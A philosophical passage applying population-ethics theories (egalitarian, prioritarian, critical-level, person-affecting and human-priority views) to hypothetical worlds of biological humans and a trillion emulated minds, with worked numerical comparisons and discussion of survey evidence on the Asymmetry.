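Egalitarians can't rank worlds by equality alone. H and R are perfectly equal, but so is a world where everyone is in agony. The philosopher Larry Temkin (2001), in *Inequality*, concludes that egalitarians must be pluralists, who also value other things such as welfare. Parfit, in *Equality or Priority?*, says that a pluralist egalitarian has no principled way to weigh equality against welfare, and can only say that a particular balance seems right. When worlds differ in size, an egalitarian must also decide whether to weigh equality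 against total or average welfare.

### Scores adjusted for inequality

The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. For two groups with no inequality within either group, it equals the richer group's share of welfare minus its share of the population. The humans in M have 28.6% of the welfare and make up 1.0% of the population, so M's Gini coefficient is about 0.28.

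A simple way to combine equality with welfare is to multiply total or average welfare by one minus the Gini coefficient.

| World | Gini | Adjusted total (billions) | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0 | 500 | 50 |
| R | 0 | 800 | 80 |
| M | 0.28 | 2,028 | 2.01 |
| P | 0.19 | 2,025 | 2.00 |

The adjustments do not change how a totalist or an averagist would rank the worlds. M is four times as good as H by the adjusted totals and 25 times worse by the adjusted averages, and M's inequality explains little of that difference.

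The adjustment matters more when the ems' lives are only slightly good. On the adjusted total, M ranks above R only if the ems' welfare is above about 0.78, and above H only if it is above about 0.49. The totalist thresholds are 0 and −0.3. Adding a trillion lives at 0.5 to R would therefore make it worse, even though each of those lives is worth living.

The number of ems has a stranger effect. Suppose they join R gradually, always at welfare 2. The Gini coefficient rises to 0.73 at about 63 billion ems and then falls, since by then most people are equally poor. The adjusted total drops from 800 to about 250 and doesn't get back to 800 until there are 380 billion ems. Someone using this formula would oppose creating 100 billion ems but favor creating a trillion. It is hard to see why an em's existence should be regrettable when too few others share its poverty but not when enough do.

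Human gains also count for almost nothing. Humans have 300 billion more units of welfare in M than in P, but M's adjusted total is only 3 billion higher, because the extra inequality cancels 99% of the gain. An egalitarian might reasonably discount gains to the rich, but probably not by that much.

### What a trillion ems could complain about

Temkin starts from individuals rather than a single statistic. He holds that it is unfair, and therefore bad, for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. Everyone in a world except the best-off has a complaint about its inequality. In M, no human has a complaint, but every em does, because no em chose to be one.

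The size of an em's complaint depends on the comparison. An em is 78 points below the humans but only 0.77 below the average. If it has a separate complaint about each person who is better off, its complaints add up to 780 billion points.

Temkin finds plausible reasons to think that inequality with a few rich and many poor is relatively mild, and others to think that it is the worst kind. One reason to think it mild in M is that, if welfare could be moved between people, equality would take 77 points from each human and give each em less than one. Another is that nobody has singled out any em for bad treatment, since each lives as well as 99% of the population. But nearly everyone in M is much worse off than the best-off. M also resembles medieval Europe as Temkin's audiences picture it, with a few nobles living in luxury above a mass of struggling peasants. That is a common answer when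 he asks them to name the worst periods of inequality in history.

He argues that at least twelve such considerations influence our judgments about inequality, and that they often conflict. So egalitarians could agree on every fact about M and still disagree about how bad its inequality is.

Temkin also cares about more than the size of the gap between the groups. He compares two societies in which a few people are well off and most are not. In one, a hereditary aristocracy holds the good positions, and in the other, everyone has an equal chance at birth of getting one. He thinks the second is better, though still unfair to those who lose. M resembles the aristocracy, because an em can't become a biological human by working hard. If the groups changed places halfway through their lives, so that everyone's lifetime total was equal, he would still think there was something wrong with the inequality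 in each half.

*The Levelling-Down Objection and the additive measure of the badness of inequality* (Gustafsson 2020) describes Temkin's preferred measure of inequality as the sum of the undeserved differences between all pairs of people. M has 10 billion humans and a trillion ems, with a gap of 78 between each human and each em, which gives 7.8 × 10²³ units of complaint. Doubling both groups would quadruple this figure but leave the Gini coefficient unchanged.

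Temkin himself noticed an awkward result he called the "Repellant Conclusion". However extreme the inequality in one world, a large enough population with tiny gaps has worse inequality, even if everyone in it is better off than everyone in the first world. In *Egalitarian Concerns and Population Change*, Arrhenius (2013) responded by also giving positive value to each pair of people who are equally well off. M has about fifty such pairs for every unequal pair, and nearly all of them are pairs of ems. H has no inequality, but it has only one ten-thousandth as many equal pairs as M. If equal pairs count for enough, M is better than H even in terms of equality.

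### Inequality that harms nobody

Parfit accepted that natural inequality might seem a bad feature of a world like P, where the worse-off group lives far away. But he denied that this could justify thinking the group should never have existed, and asked why they were "such a blot on the Universe". In ordinary cases, people object to inequality partly because the worse-off could have had more. If the ems in P had never existed, there would be perfect equality, but neither they nor the humans would be better off.

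This resembles the levelling-down objection to egalitarianism. Suppose every human in M falls from 80 to 2 and the ems gain nothing. M is now perfectly equal, so an egalitarian must say that it has improved in one respect. The objection is that a change can't be an improvement in any respect if it is worse for some people and better for nobody.

Temkin accepts that levelling down is an improvement in one respect. As Gustafsson quotes him, he thinks a world where only some people are blind is in some respect worse than one where everyone is, but he doesn't think we should blind everybody. Parfit (2012) replied in *Utilitas* that moderate egalitarians don't escape the levelling-down objection by giving the right overall verdict, because a moral theory can also be wrong about which facts make an outcome better.

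Gustafsson shows that if complaints simply add up, egalitarians struggle to deny even that levelling down is an overall improvement. Levelling the humans in M down to 2 removes 7.8 × 10²³ units of complaint but also 7.8 × 10¹¹ units of welfare. To avoid calling this an improvement overall, an egalitarian must give a unit of complaint less than a trillionth of the weight of a unit of welfare. With ten trillion ems, the weight would have to be less than a ten-trillionth. It would have to keep shrinking without limit as the number of ems grew, so Gustafsson concludes that it must be practically zero.

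Such a small weight also places M above the other worlds, at least for an egalitarian who adds up welfare. It subtracts at most 780 billion units for M's inequality, which leaves more than 2,000 billion, well above R's 800 billion and H's 500 billion. Arrhenius's equal pairs make the levelling-down problem worse, because levelling down also turns every unequal pair into an equal one.

Egalitarians can avoid this by using a measure that doesn't grow with the population. Levelling the humans down still counts as a change for the worse, because it lowers M's Gini-adjusted total from 2,028 billion to 2,020 billion. But the humans lose 780 billion units, while the score falls by only 8 billion.

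Another way out is to deny that inequality is bad in itself. Parfit distinguishes "Telic" egalitarians, who think it is, from "Deontic" ones, who object to it only when it involves injustice. A Telic egalitarian would naturally regret that Stone Age hunters were worse off than people now, and would find fault with P for the same reason. A Deontic egalitarian sees nothing wrong with either, because nobody has done anything unjust, but might object to M, where the two groups share an economy and the humans may be exploiting the ems.

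### Sharing as the next step

In the conference draft *Mere Addition and the Separateness of Persons*, Rendall (2012) offered another reason to object to the inequality. He accepted that it isn't bad in itself, but argued that because of it, the right thing to do next is to move to a worse world.

His example begins with one person, Robinson, who has a very good life. It then adds a million people who work ten hours a day in cold, badly furnished sweatshops and whose lives are barely worth living. Putting Robinson to work as well would pay for heating, padded chairs and a radio for everyone.

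Rendall thinks that Robinson's life alone is better than a million and one slightly improved sweatshop lives. He supports this by noting that most of us, choosing for ourselves, would take seventy good years over seventy million years in a heated sweatshop. But once the workers exist, refusing to help them would mean sacrificing a million people's comfort to preserve one person's good life. Robinson can say that his good years matter more to him than any number of radios, but the workers can answer that they have only their own lives to live, not his.

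R corresponds to Robinson alone, and M to Robinson with the workers. Suppose sharing the humans' wealth would put all 1.01 trillion people at 3. As in Huemer's argument, that would be better than M. But on Rendall's view, a world where everyone is at 3 is worse than R, however many people it contains. Creating the ems would therefore make it right to move to a world worse than R. In the draft, he concludes that this makes M worse than R.

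He compares it to a promise made by a father who means to give a coin to Oxfam but, on a whim, promises his daughter a stick of chewing gum. Breaking the promise would now disappoint her so much that he should buy the gum instead. Everyone is smiling, but the promise has had a bad effect, because he should now do something worse than what he had planned.

The argument applies only if sharing is possible. If nobody can move wealth between the humans and the ems in P, Rendall has no objection to those ems. The ems in M are more of a problem for him because humans could help them.

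Parfit had warned against rejecting A+ just because it is worse than B and B is worse than A. That only restates the paradox, since it gives no reason to give up the belief that A+ is no worse than A rather than one of the other beliefs. Rendall does give a reason, which is that adding people leads to a worse outcome. But the world where everyone is at 3 comes about only if the humans in M share their money. At most, the argument gives generous people a reason not to create ems whom they would later feel bound to help, but it doesn't show that M, as it stands, is worse than R.

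Rendall gave up this argument in the version of *Mere Addition and the Separateness of Persons* published in the *Journal of Philosophy*. There he held that the world with the added people is at least as good as the original and that sharing improves it, but that the original is better than the shared world. On this view, "better than" is not transitive.

Rendall explains the paradox by saying that we compare the worlds in two ways. When everyone within each world is equally well off, we can choose as one person would between lives, and a single good life may beat any number of poor ones. When some people would gain at others' expense, we have to add up the gains and losses. Rendall admits that this doesn't solve the paradox. Temkin also takes failures of transitivity seriously but, according to the review of *Rethinking the Good* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues only that we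 must give up either transitivity or something else that seems obvious.

In both papers, Rendall recommends stopping at the last world in which everyone's life is clearly satisfactory. Below that, people might no longer be able to appreciate beauty, form deep relationships or accomplish much beyond staying alive. The boundary is vague, because one more pricked thumb can't turn a successful life into a failed one. Rendall therefore thinks it may be wise to stop a little early.

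If a life at 50 is satisfactory and a life at 3 is not, he would stop at R rather than add a trillion ems at 2. He would not have this objection to adding ems at 50, because sharing would then leave everyone slightly above 50. If a society already has the poorer group, the 2012 draft recommends sharing anyway and then having fewer children, so that as many of the next generation as possible have satisfactory lives. For ems, that would mean making fewer copies.

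### Priority for the worse off

Prioritarianism is the view that a gain in welfare matters more the worse off its recipient is. Unlike an egalitarian, a prioritarian doesn't compare people with each other. An em's gain gets extra weight because the em's welfare is only 2, and it would get the same weight if there were no humans. Levelling the humans down is therefore not an improvement in any respect.

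One way to give priority to the worse off is to count each life as the square root of its welfare, so that each additional unit of welfare counts for less than the one before.

| World | Sum of square roots (billions) | Average square root |
|---|---|---|
| H | 71 | 7.07 |
| R | 89 | 8.94 |
| M | 1,504 | 1.49 |
| P | 1,485 | 1.47 |

A prioritarian who adds up these values ranks M above H by 21 to 1, compared with 5.6 to 1 for a totalist. Raising a human from 50 to 80 adds 1.9 to the sum, and creating an em at 2 adds 1.4. The human's 30 extra units count for only slightly more than the em's 2 because the em's are the first units in a life, which prioritarians weight most heavily.

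In *On Giving Priority to Possible Future People* (2007), the philosopher Nils Holtug points out that a total prioritarian must accept the repugnant conclusion and also a "super-repugnant" one, that a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than ten billion excellent lives even if its *total* welfare is lower. If we sum the square roots of each individual's welfare, a little over 50 billion ems at 2 would outrank H, with about 100 billion units of welfare against H's 500 billion. A totalist would need more than 250 billion ems.

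Holtug once thought this made totalism the better view for comparing populations, but he changed his mind. Prioritarians also give extra weight to lives below zero, so they need more mildly bad lives than totalists do to outweigh a given number of terrible ones. For the same reason, they think creating one person at −10 does more harm than creating another at 10 does good.

Square roots can't show this because they aren't defined for negative welfare. The gentler curve 1 − e^(−w/50), where w is a person's welfare, is. It puts M ahead of H by about 7.5 to 1, so the choice of square roots accounted for much of the ratio of 21. But with this curve, M beats H only if the ems' welfare is above about −0.08, a stricter limit than the totalist's.

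The curve makes a much larger difference when ems' lives vary. A totalist sees no loss in the version of M with 900 billion ems at 10 and 100 billion at −70. On this curve, the miserable ems outweigh everyone else, making that world worse than an empty one. Many people who dislike the super-repugnant conclusion will find this ranking more sensible than the totalist's.

Holtug also notes that repugnant conclusions become less disturbing when everyone has a better life. If the ems' welfare were 50 instead of 2, few people would be appalled that enough of them could outweigh a smaller number of ecstatic humans. He thinks prioritarians can explain this well, because the worst-off are then no longer badly off.

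A prioritarian could avoid the super-repugnant conclusion by averaging. In the table, ranking by the average square root gives R first, then H, M and P, the same order as ordinary averaging. H's score is about 5 times M's, compared with 18 times under ordinary averaging. Holtug lists this option but finds it unpromising. It still implies that adding a trillion lives worth living to R makes the outcome worse, even though the addition harms nobody.

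Holtug also considers giving priority to the worse off only among people who exist in both worlds, and adding up the welfare of everyone else. A prioritarian could then value M's ems as a totalist does while still giving priority among the humans. But the same person's welfare would count differently depending on which world we compared theirs with, and Holtug shows that the resulting rankings aren't transitive.

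*The Welfare Diffusion Objection to Prioritarianism* grants that prioritarians' view about a fixed group of people doesn't directly imply anything about how many people there should be. But it argues that they are implicitly committed to principles that do, and that these principles make it desirable to spread less welfare more thinly over more people. If so, prioritarians can't avoid the problem by refusing to compare M with worlds of different sizes.

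In *Against Equality and Priority*, Huemer (2012) argues against both egalitarians and prioritarians, using premises much like those of his earlier proof. He again relies on transitivity and Modal Pareto, but adds a broader welfare premise, that a world is better if it has higher total and average welfare and no more inequality.

By the welfare premise, R, with 10 billion humans at 80, is better than an equal world of 1.01 trillion people at 0.79, because R has a slightly higher total and a much higher average. If a life at 0.01 is better for an em than no life, then by Modal Pareto, a world with the humans at 80.1 and a trillion ems at 0.01 is better than R. So this extremely unequal world is better than the equal one.

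Total prioritarians reject the welfare premise because they prefer the equal world to R. In this case, their position is the super-repugnant conclusion again. Average prioritarians reject Modal Pareto because the ems lower the average even though every human gains. Both premises are hard to give up, but an egalitarian who already doubts mere addition has a reason to doubt Modal Pareto too.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* says that the prioritarian literature generally takes the relevant population to be all human persons, which the entry calls problematic because it leaves out other animals. If ems were left out too, M would still be better than H, by 89 to 71, purely because humans are richer.

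### Power and standing

M could come in two versions. In the first, hardware owners may pause, edit or delete the ems that run on their machines, but they are kind and never do. In the second, the law forbids it. If the ems have equally good lives in both, every formula so far gives the two versions the same score.

Relational egalitarians think this leaves out what matters most. They want people who share an economy and a state to deal with each other as equals, without one group living at another's mercy. The ems in the first version are subject to the owners' power even if the owners never use it. An em that knows its landlord can delete it has good reason to be deferential, even if its life is pleasant.

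Parfit mentions similar harms, noting that inequality can put some people in the power of others and that it may be bad for people to be servile even if they never feel worse for it. But he regards these as bad effects of inequality, not as reasons to think inequality itself is bad. A relational egalitarian objects to the relations themselves. Schmidt and Juijn, in *Inequality and the Long Term Future*, list relational inequality as a separate objection alongside fairness, justice and equality of opportunity. Their own argument is that inequality is bad for the long-term future, which would give even a totalist a reason to oppose it.

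This concern doesn't apply to P, where the groups never interact. In M, whether it applies depends on institutions. Ems would need a right to refuse copying and editing, and legal personhood so that only a court could order their deletion. They would also need somewhere to run after leaving a job. A public reserve of hardware could provide that, so that even ems without savings could quit.

Political equality is harder to arrange. If every em can vote, whoever can afford the most copies can buy an election. A state could make new copies wait before voting, or give each clan a fixed number of votes, but then a billion ems might have no more say than a handful of humans. If ems have no vote, the humans, who are 1% of the population, govern everyone else.

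Equal votes would instead put humans at risk. They would be a tiny minority, with a shrinking share of the wealth, among voters who mostly think a thousand times faster. Humans could be far better off than the ems and still depend on them to keep their property and stay safe. To protect both groups, a constitution would need to guarantee some human rights that an em majority could not revoke, without giving humans a permanent veto over how ems live.

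## Views that count new lives for less, or humans for more

Totalists count an em's welfare in full, even though the em would have missed nothing if nobody had created it. On several rival views, new lives count for less, or for nothing. Other people accept that ems have welfare but would give more weight to human welfare.

### A higher bar for new lives

A critical level is a welfare level above zero that a new life must exceed to make the world better. If the critical level is c, the value of a world is

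V = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c)

A life at exactly c adds no value, and a life between 0 and c makes the world worse even though that life is worth living. Totalism is the special case in which c is 0.

M has 101 times as many people as H or R, so its score falls much faster as the critical level, c, rises. In billions, M scores 2,800 − 1,010c, H scores 500 − 10c, and R, where unfeeling machines do the work, scores 800 − 10c. M is therefore better than H only if c is below 2.3, and better than R only if c is below 2.

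| Critical level | H | R | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 800 | 2,800 |
| 1 | 490 | 790 | 1,790 |
| 2 | 480 | 780 | 780 |
| 2.3 | 477 | 777 | 477 |
| 5 | 450 | 750 | −2,250 |

A critical level of 5 rules out Parfit's original repugnant conclusion if its drab lives are at 2, since adding such lives only lowers the score. But it also makes M worse than an empty world, because each em counts as −3 even though it is glad to be alive and has harmed nobody. Adding 60 billion ems at −10 to R would lower R's score by 900 billion units, while adding the trillion ems at 2 would lower it by 3,000 billion. So someone who accepts this critical level must prefer adding the miserable ems, just as an averagist must.

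Choosing a different level replaces one problem with another. If c is 1, about five trillion ems at 1.1 would outrank H, a conclusion nearly as hard to accept as the totalist's. If c is 50, adding people at 49, who live almost as well as the humans in H, makes the world worse. Thornley (2022) concludes in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* that critical-level views cannot avoid certain repugnant and sadistic conclusions.

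### A range instead of a level

Some philosophers replace the single critical level with a range. On the version Nebel sets out, one world is at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high at every level in the range. If M scores higher at some levels and H at others, neither world is better, and they aren't exactly equal. This is the relation Parfit suggested for A and A+, and the philosopher Ruth Chang calls it parity.

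With a range from 0 to 5, M is on a par with both H and R. With a range from 0 to 2.2, the human gains are large enough to make M better than H, but M is still on a par with R. This seems a reasonable description of the attitude many people have to a trillion drab lives, which they don't regret but wouldn't give up anything to create.

A critical range also implies parity in cases where it seems much less reasonable. Suppose the humans in M were at 0 instead of 80. At a critical level of 0, M would still score higher than H, by 2,000 billion to 500 billion, so with a range from 0 to 5 it would not be worse than H. All 10 billion humans would have lost everything that made their lives worth living, yet the change would not count as worse because the ems exist. If the ems are neutral, it is hard to see how their existence could make that difference.

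On this view, the two additions to R are also on a par, because adding the contented ems is better at a critical level of 0 and adding the 60 billion miserable ones is better at 5. Nebel calls the general result the weak sadistic conclusion: adding people whose lives are bad is not always worse than adding people whose lives are good. Raising the bottom of the range to 3 makes the problem worse, because adding the miserable ems is then better at every level in the range.

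Nebel also agrees with the philosopher John Broome's objection that the range is arbitrary. Parity usually arises when two different values conflict. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between fighting in the Second World War and staying home with his mother, and there may be no exact rate at which honour trades against love. But if A+ simply has more good lives than A, it has more of the same value, and nothing seems to conflict with it. One could reply that each critical level is a respect in which a world can be better or worse. Nebel compares this to saying that someone is a better president in one respect because some pundit says so.

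Imprecision may also have another source. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, in *The structure of critical sets*, attribute failures of comparability to the difficulty of saying what makes a life valuable and of comparing different people's welfare. Both difficulties are severe for ems. Nobody knows how to compare a pleasant hour for a mind running a thousand times faster than ours with a pleasant hour for a human. This is a good reason to avoid precise rankings of M, but it applies to an em's welfare whether or not the em is a new person.

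### Excellent lives first

Nebel thinks incommensurable values can help if the incommensurability is between goods within lives. One good is *lexically superior* to another if some amount of it is better than any amount of the other. Parfit's later view, which he called perfectionism, has this form. It holds that no increase in welfare can make up for losing the best things in life. On Nebel's version, lexical total utilitarianism, no population of lives barely worth living can contain a greater sum of welfare than a population of excellent lives.

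In a simple model of this idea, we rank worlds by the total welfare in excellent lives, and use the total welfare in other lives only to break ties. If a life with welfare above 40 is excellent, the ranking from best to worst is as follows.

| World | Welfare in excellent lives (billions) | Welfare in other lives (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| M | 800 | 2,000 |
| R | 800 | 0 |
| P (ems around a distant star) | 500 | 2,000 |
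| H | 500 | 0 |
| M with everyone at 3 | 0 | 3,030 |
| Z (a trillion people at 2) | 0 | 2,000 |

M ranks first and Z last. M keeps its 10 billion excellent human lives, so the ems are a pure addition, while Z has drab lives instead of excellent ones. Someone with this view can accept mere addition and benign addition but rejects the next step in Huemer's proof, which levels everyone at 3.

The view also gives a reason to keep humans alive that doesn't depend on their being human, since no number of ems with a welfare level of 2 could replace them. But if ems were at 90 and humans at 30, the view would give the same reason to keep the ems alive.

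The drawback of this view is the attitude to the worse off that Parfit called Elitism. In this simple model, raising a single human from 80 to 81 matters more than raising a trillion ems from 2 to 3. The boundary also matters far too much, since 10 billion people at 41 outrank any number of people at 39, whose lives are barely different. Nebel proposes to bring parity back here, where there are different kinds of welfare to weigh against each other. This should soften the boundary, because a slightly less excellent life need be neither decisively better nor decisively worse than a great many good ones. But anyone who gives excellent lives this kind of superiority must still put the humans ahead of the ems at some point.

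### People who exist anyway

The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973, "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people" (quoted by Caviola and colleagues). This idea underlies person-affecting views, which judge outcomes by how they affect people who would exist anyway.

On a narrow version, we compare two worlds by looking only at people who exist in both. M is better than H because all 10 billion humans gain 30 points. M and R tie because the humans are equally well off in both and the comparison ignores the happy ems. P and H tie for the same reason.

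Large social changes usually alter who gets born, so after a few generations almost nobody exists in both outcomes and there is little to compare under a narrow view. The em era largely avoids this problem because it lasts only a year or two, so nearly all the humans who live through it are already alive when it begins.

The ties cause more trouble. A version of M with the same ems at 5 instead of 2 would also tie with R, so it should tie with M. But it must be better than M, because the same trillion ems exist in both and are better off in it. According to *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics* (Spears 2019), Broome showed that any complete and transitive ranking that respects such improvements must take account of how well off possible people would be. Defenders can replace ties with parity, which brings back the problems of critical ranges, or let the comparison between two worlds depend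 on which other worlds are available.

In the variant of M where a billion humans have no assets, those humans lose and the owners gain, so a narrow view needs a rule for weighing gains against losses. Adding up the changes gives a net gain of 300 billion units over H, the same as for M. If the rule is that nobody may lose, the variant isn't better than H. If the rule is to minimize the largest individual complaint, H is better, because a human without assets loses 42 points in the variant, while an owner would miss out on only 38 in H.

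The last approach seems closest to the idea behind person-affecting views, that an outcome can't be bad unless it is bad *for* somebody. Under this approach, the owners could also change the verdict by transferring welfare to everyone else. If they could do so one for one, about 4.7 points from each owner would bring everyone else back to 50.

### Miserable lives still count

Strict neutrality about new people would also mean that creating someone in constant agony does no harm, which hardly anyone accepts. Most person-affecting theorists therefore adopt what Jeff McMahan named the Asymmetry: if a life would be bad, that is a reason not to create it, but if it would be good, that is no reason to create it.

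Frick's *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (2014) defends the Asymmetry. According to Spears, Frick's explanation is that our reasons to give people welfare are conditional on their existence. Similarly, I have a reason to keep any promise I make, but this gives me no reason to make promises. On this view, anyone who created an em would have reason to give it a good life, even if they had no reason to create it.

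If every em is at 2, the Asymmetry changes nothing, and M still ties with R. But one miserable em among a trillion makes M worse than R, because the other ems' good lives don't count in M's favor. Compared with H, M has human gains that do count, and they total 300 billion units. About 4.3 billion ems at −70, fewer than one in 200, would cancel them. In the version of M with 900 billion ems at 10 and 100 billion at −70, the bad lives outweigh the human gains more than twentyfold. Since Hanson names mind theft as a route to torture, someone who accepts the Asymmetry has to care much more about how often ems are tortured this way than about how well a typical em lives.

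The same reasoning applies to human children, some of whom will have terrible lives. Caviola and colleagues note that some philosophers think the Asymmetry should lead us to favour human extinction, though others dispute this. A softer version lets good new lives offset bad ones but never add value beyond that. The 900 billion contented ems would then make up for the 100 billion in misery, and M would tie with R again. This avoids the conclusion about extinction, but it also means that the suffering of some ems no longer counts against M because other ems are happy.

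### Do most people accept the Asymmetry?

Philosophers often defend the Asymmetry as intuitive, so Spears tested whether other people find it so. In 2014 he recruited American participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They read about a happy couple who had two children and were unsure whether to have a third. They then judged whether each of seven possible facts counted morally in favour of having the child, counted against it, or was irrelevant. One possible fact was that the child would have an especially good and happy life, and another was that its life would be especially bad and not worth living. A second group rated only the good and bad lives, on a nine-point scale.

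| Which facts matter morally | First group (232 people) | Second group (186 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Only that the life would be bad (the Asymmetry) | 12.5% | 15.1% |
| Only that it would be good | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Neither | 8.6% | 7.0% |

The order of the questions affected the answers. In the first group, about 80% of those who saw the bad life first said that both facts mattered, compared with 68% of those who saw the good life first. The difference appeared mainly among people who did poorly on three trick arithmetic questions, which psychologists use to measure whether someone checks a first impulse. Spears takes this as a sign that some people are drawn to the Asymmetry at first but drop it when they reflect.

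In a later study, each of 426 participants learned where the child's life would fall on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best. Each step up the ladder raised the share who counted this position in favour by about 5 percentage points and lowered the share who counted it against by about 9. So participants may have given bad lives more weight than good ones, but still given good ones some weight.

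Aaron argues that the answers don't show what Spears thinks they show. A happy child might be a joy to the rest of the family. Knowing the child would be happy also removes the worry that it might be seriously ill, which is different from giving a reason to have the child. Participants couldn't say this because they could only answer for, against or irrelevant. Aaron also notes that in the ladder studies, at most about 47% counted even the best possible life as a reason in favour.

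Spears had partly anticipated the first point. He ran another study with 264 people, and telling half of them that everyone except the child would be equally well off either way made no difference to their answers. In *Reply to Aaron*, Spears (2022) adds that an intuition is supposed to come before theory, so if isolating it takes so much philosophical care, it is just another scholarly claim. He seems right that the Asymmetry can't rest on a consensus, whether the true share who accept it is a quarter or a half. But Aaron's worry about the options is reasonable, and the three-quarters figure is probably too high.

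Caviola and colleagues asked 157 people to imagine a world of a million people at welfare 0 and rate the effect of adding one more, on a scale where 4 meant that the world would be equally good. Adding someone at 100 scored 5.06 and adding someone at −100 scored 3.08, so participants thought the happy person improved the world about as much as the unhappy one worsened it. These results give little support to adding ems at welfare 2, though, since both studies found the clearest approval for lives that were extremely good.

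### Putting humans first

The remaining way to resist the totalist is to say that human lives matter more. Bryan Caplan and Hanson argued about this in June 2016. Hanson had rated the loss of humanity soon after ems arrive as a fall from 5 to 4.9, while Caplan thought nothing could be worse. On Econlib (2016), Caplan added that treating extinction as a minor drawback of progress made Hanson's other baffling moral views look sensible by comparison. He was sure that Hanson would be horrified to watch robots kill everyone he knew, and couldn't see why Hanson felt no need to reconcile that horror with his optimism about the distant future.

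Hanson's scale runs from the worst case to the best, so 0 doesn't represent an empty future, and only the differences between his ratings mean much. He rates a future that reaches the em era 3 points above one without AI, and losing the humans lowers the rating by 0.1, a thirtieth of that gain. But in M, humans have 29% of the welfare. Hanson can rate their loss so low because he was judging the whole future, in which he evidently expects the descendants of ems to matter far more than humans.

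Three different beliefs could support Caplan's side, and they have different implications for M.

**Ems may feel nothing.** Caplan gives this reason most often. In Bet On It's *Is It Really Conscious?*, he points out that nobody observes anyone else's feelings, and that we already ignore many things that express feelings, such as diaries, films and chess programs. If ems are like these, talk of their welfare is nonsense, and preferring trillions of them to humanity could be "the greatest normative error ever made". He also complains that Hanson's book devotes perhaps 2% of its length to biological humans, when a true agnostic about em consciousness would have given them about half. Hanson replies in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em* that he calls ems "people" for readability, not to make a philosophical claim, and that little happens to humans during the em era. But Caplan concedes on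 Econlib (2016) that neglecting humans would make sense if ems were "literally conscious".

So this belief doesn't give humans special priority. It turns M into R, which is still much better than H. Caplan ends his critical review, *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (Bet On It), by saying he hopes the age of em comes, though he thinks it astronomically unlikely.

Doubt about whether ems are conscious isn't enough to support Caplan's claim that an infinite population of them would not mitigate human extinction. If an em with a welfare of 2 has a 1% chance of being conscious, its expected welfare is 0.02, and 40 trillion such ems would match the humans' 800 billion units. That is a hundred times as many as it would take if ems were certain to be conscious, but it is still finite. Caplan would have to be certain that ems feel nothing, or have some other reason for his claim.

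**Humans are our own kind.** Hanson invites readers to imagine the lives of their descendants, meaning ems. Caplan replies that he sees the biological humans as his descendants, and he believes almost everyone else sees them that way too. People may reasonably care more about their own children than about strangers, and perhaps they may likewise favour their own species.

Such partiality gives humans a reason to protect humans, but ems would have an equally good reason to favour ems, so it doesn't make a world without humans worse from everyone's point of view. It is also unclear where kinship ends. An em made from a grandmother's brain would remember bringing up her children, and might care about them more than any human stranger does. One Econlib reader asked Caplan to suppose that everyone woke up tomorrow running on computers, mentally unchanged and with cheap robot bodies. Someone who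 doubts that ems are conscious must consider this as bad as extinction, but it might not much bother people who only want their family and friends to survive.

**Ems have lower moral status.** A third position is that an em's welfare matters less than a human's even if the em is conscious, and that everyone, including the em, should accept this. Caplan predicted on Econlib (2016) that people would treat ems worse than non-human mammals, and more like characters in a video game. He thinks human sympathy depends heavily on whether something is an animal or a machine. He may well be right about how people would behave, but that doesn't justify the behavior.

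Counting humans for more than ems would be difficult to justify. People who rank humans above other animals usually appeal to language, reasoning, long-term plans or the ability to act morally, and by definition an em has all of these to the same degree as the person it copies. The remaining difference is the material it runs on, and Hanson mocked appeals to that difference as counting protons. Caplan's arguments are about whether ems have feelings, and he doesn't seem to offer a separate reason to discount any feelings they do have.

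Giving extra weight to humans also makes it easier to excuse harm to ems. When everyone's welfare counts equally, a totalist prefers M to H as long as the average em's welfare is above −0.3. If human welfare counts ten times as much, the limit drops to −3, so the same human gains could outweigh up to ten times as much suffering among a trillion ems. Someone who puts humans first out of fear for humanity's survival could avoid this by giving extra weight only to keeping humans alive, not to making them richer.

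## Whether the humans should share their wealth

The second step of Parfit's argument goes from A+, where one group is much better off than the other, to B, where everyone is equally well off. In the mixed world M, the matching step would be to tax the humans and give the money to the ems. The effect of the tax depends on whether anyone is allowed to make more ems once the existing ones receive the money.

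In world E, a law caps copying, so the money goes to the trillion ems that already exist. All 1.01 trillion humans and ems end up at welfare 3. In world D, copying is unrestricted and the money pays for another 500 billion ems, so everyone ends up at welfare 2.

| World | Humans | Ems | Total welfare (billions) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 10 billion at 80 | 1 trillion at 2 | 2,800 | 2.77 |
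| E | 10 billion at 3 | 1 trillion at 3 | 3,030 | 3 |
| D | 10 billion at 2 | 1.5 trillion at 2 | 3,020 | 2 |

Under Parfit's premise about equality, E is better than M, because the same people exist in both and E has more equality, a higher total and a higher average. The humans lose 770 billion units and the ems gain 1,000 billion, which fits Parfit's description of redistribution that helps the worse-off more than it harms the better-off.

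The premise doesn't apply to D, which has 500 billion more people than M and a lower average. D is perfectly equal, but no em that existed in M is better off in it. We can split the move from M to D into two steps. First, the humans fall from 80 to 2 and nobody gains, which is levelling down and cuts the total to 2,020 billion. Then 500 billion new ems arrive at 2, which raises the total to 3,020 billion. So anyone who thinks D is better than M has to say that the new lives make up for the humans' loss, and can't say that the tax helped the poor.

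A totalist does say this, but ranks E only slightly above D, and another 10 billion ems at 2 would put D ahead. A prioritarian who adds up the square roots of welfare prefers D to E even without them, by 2,135 billion to 1,749 billion. An averagist prefers E to M and M to D, and so does anyone who sets a critical level between 0.44 and 2. People who all want the humans to share could therefore disagree completely about copying.

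### Why transfers pay for copies

Suppose an em costs $2 an hour to run and earns $2 an hour, and a government then pays every em another $1 an hour from a tax on humans. At first each em has $3 an hour. But an em with a $1 stipend can accept a wage of $1 and still cover its costs, so employers can profit from running copies for work worth only a little over $1 an hour. They keep adding copies until the wage falls to $1. Each em then has $2 an hour again, but there are more ems, and the stipend subsidizes employing them.

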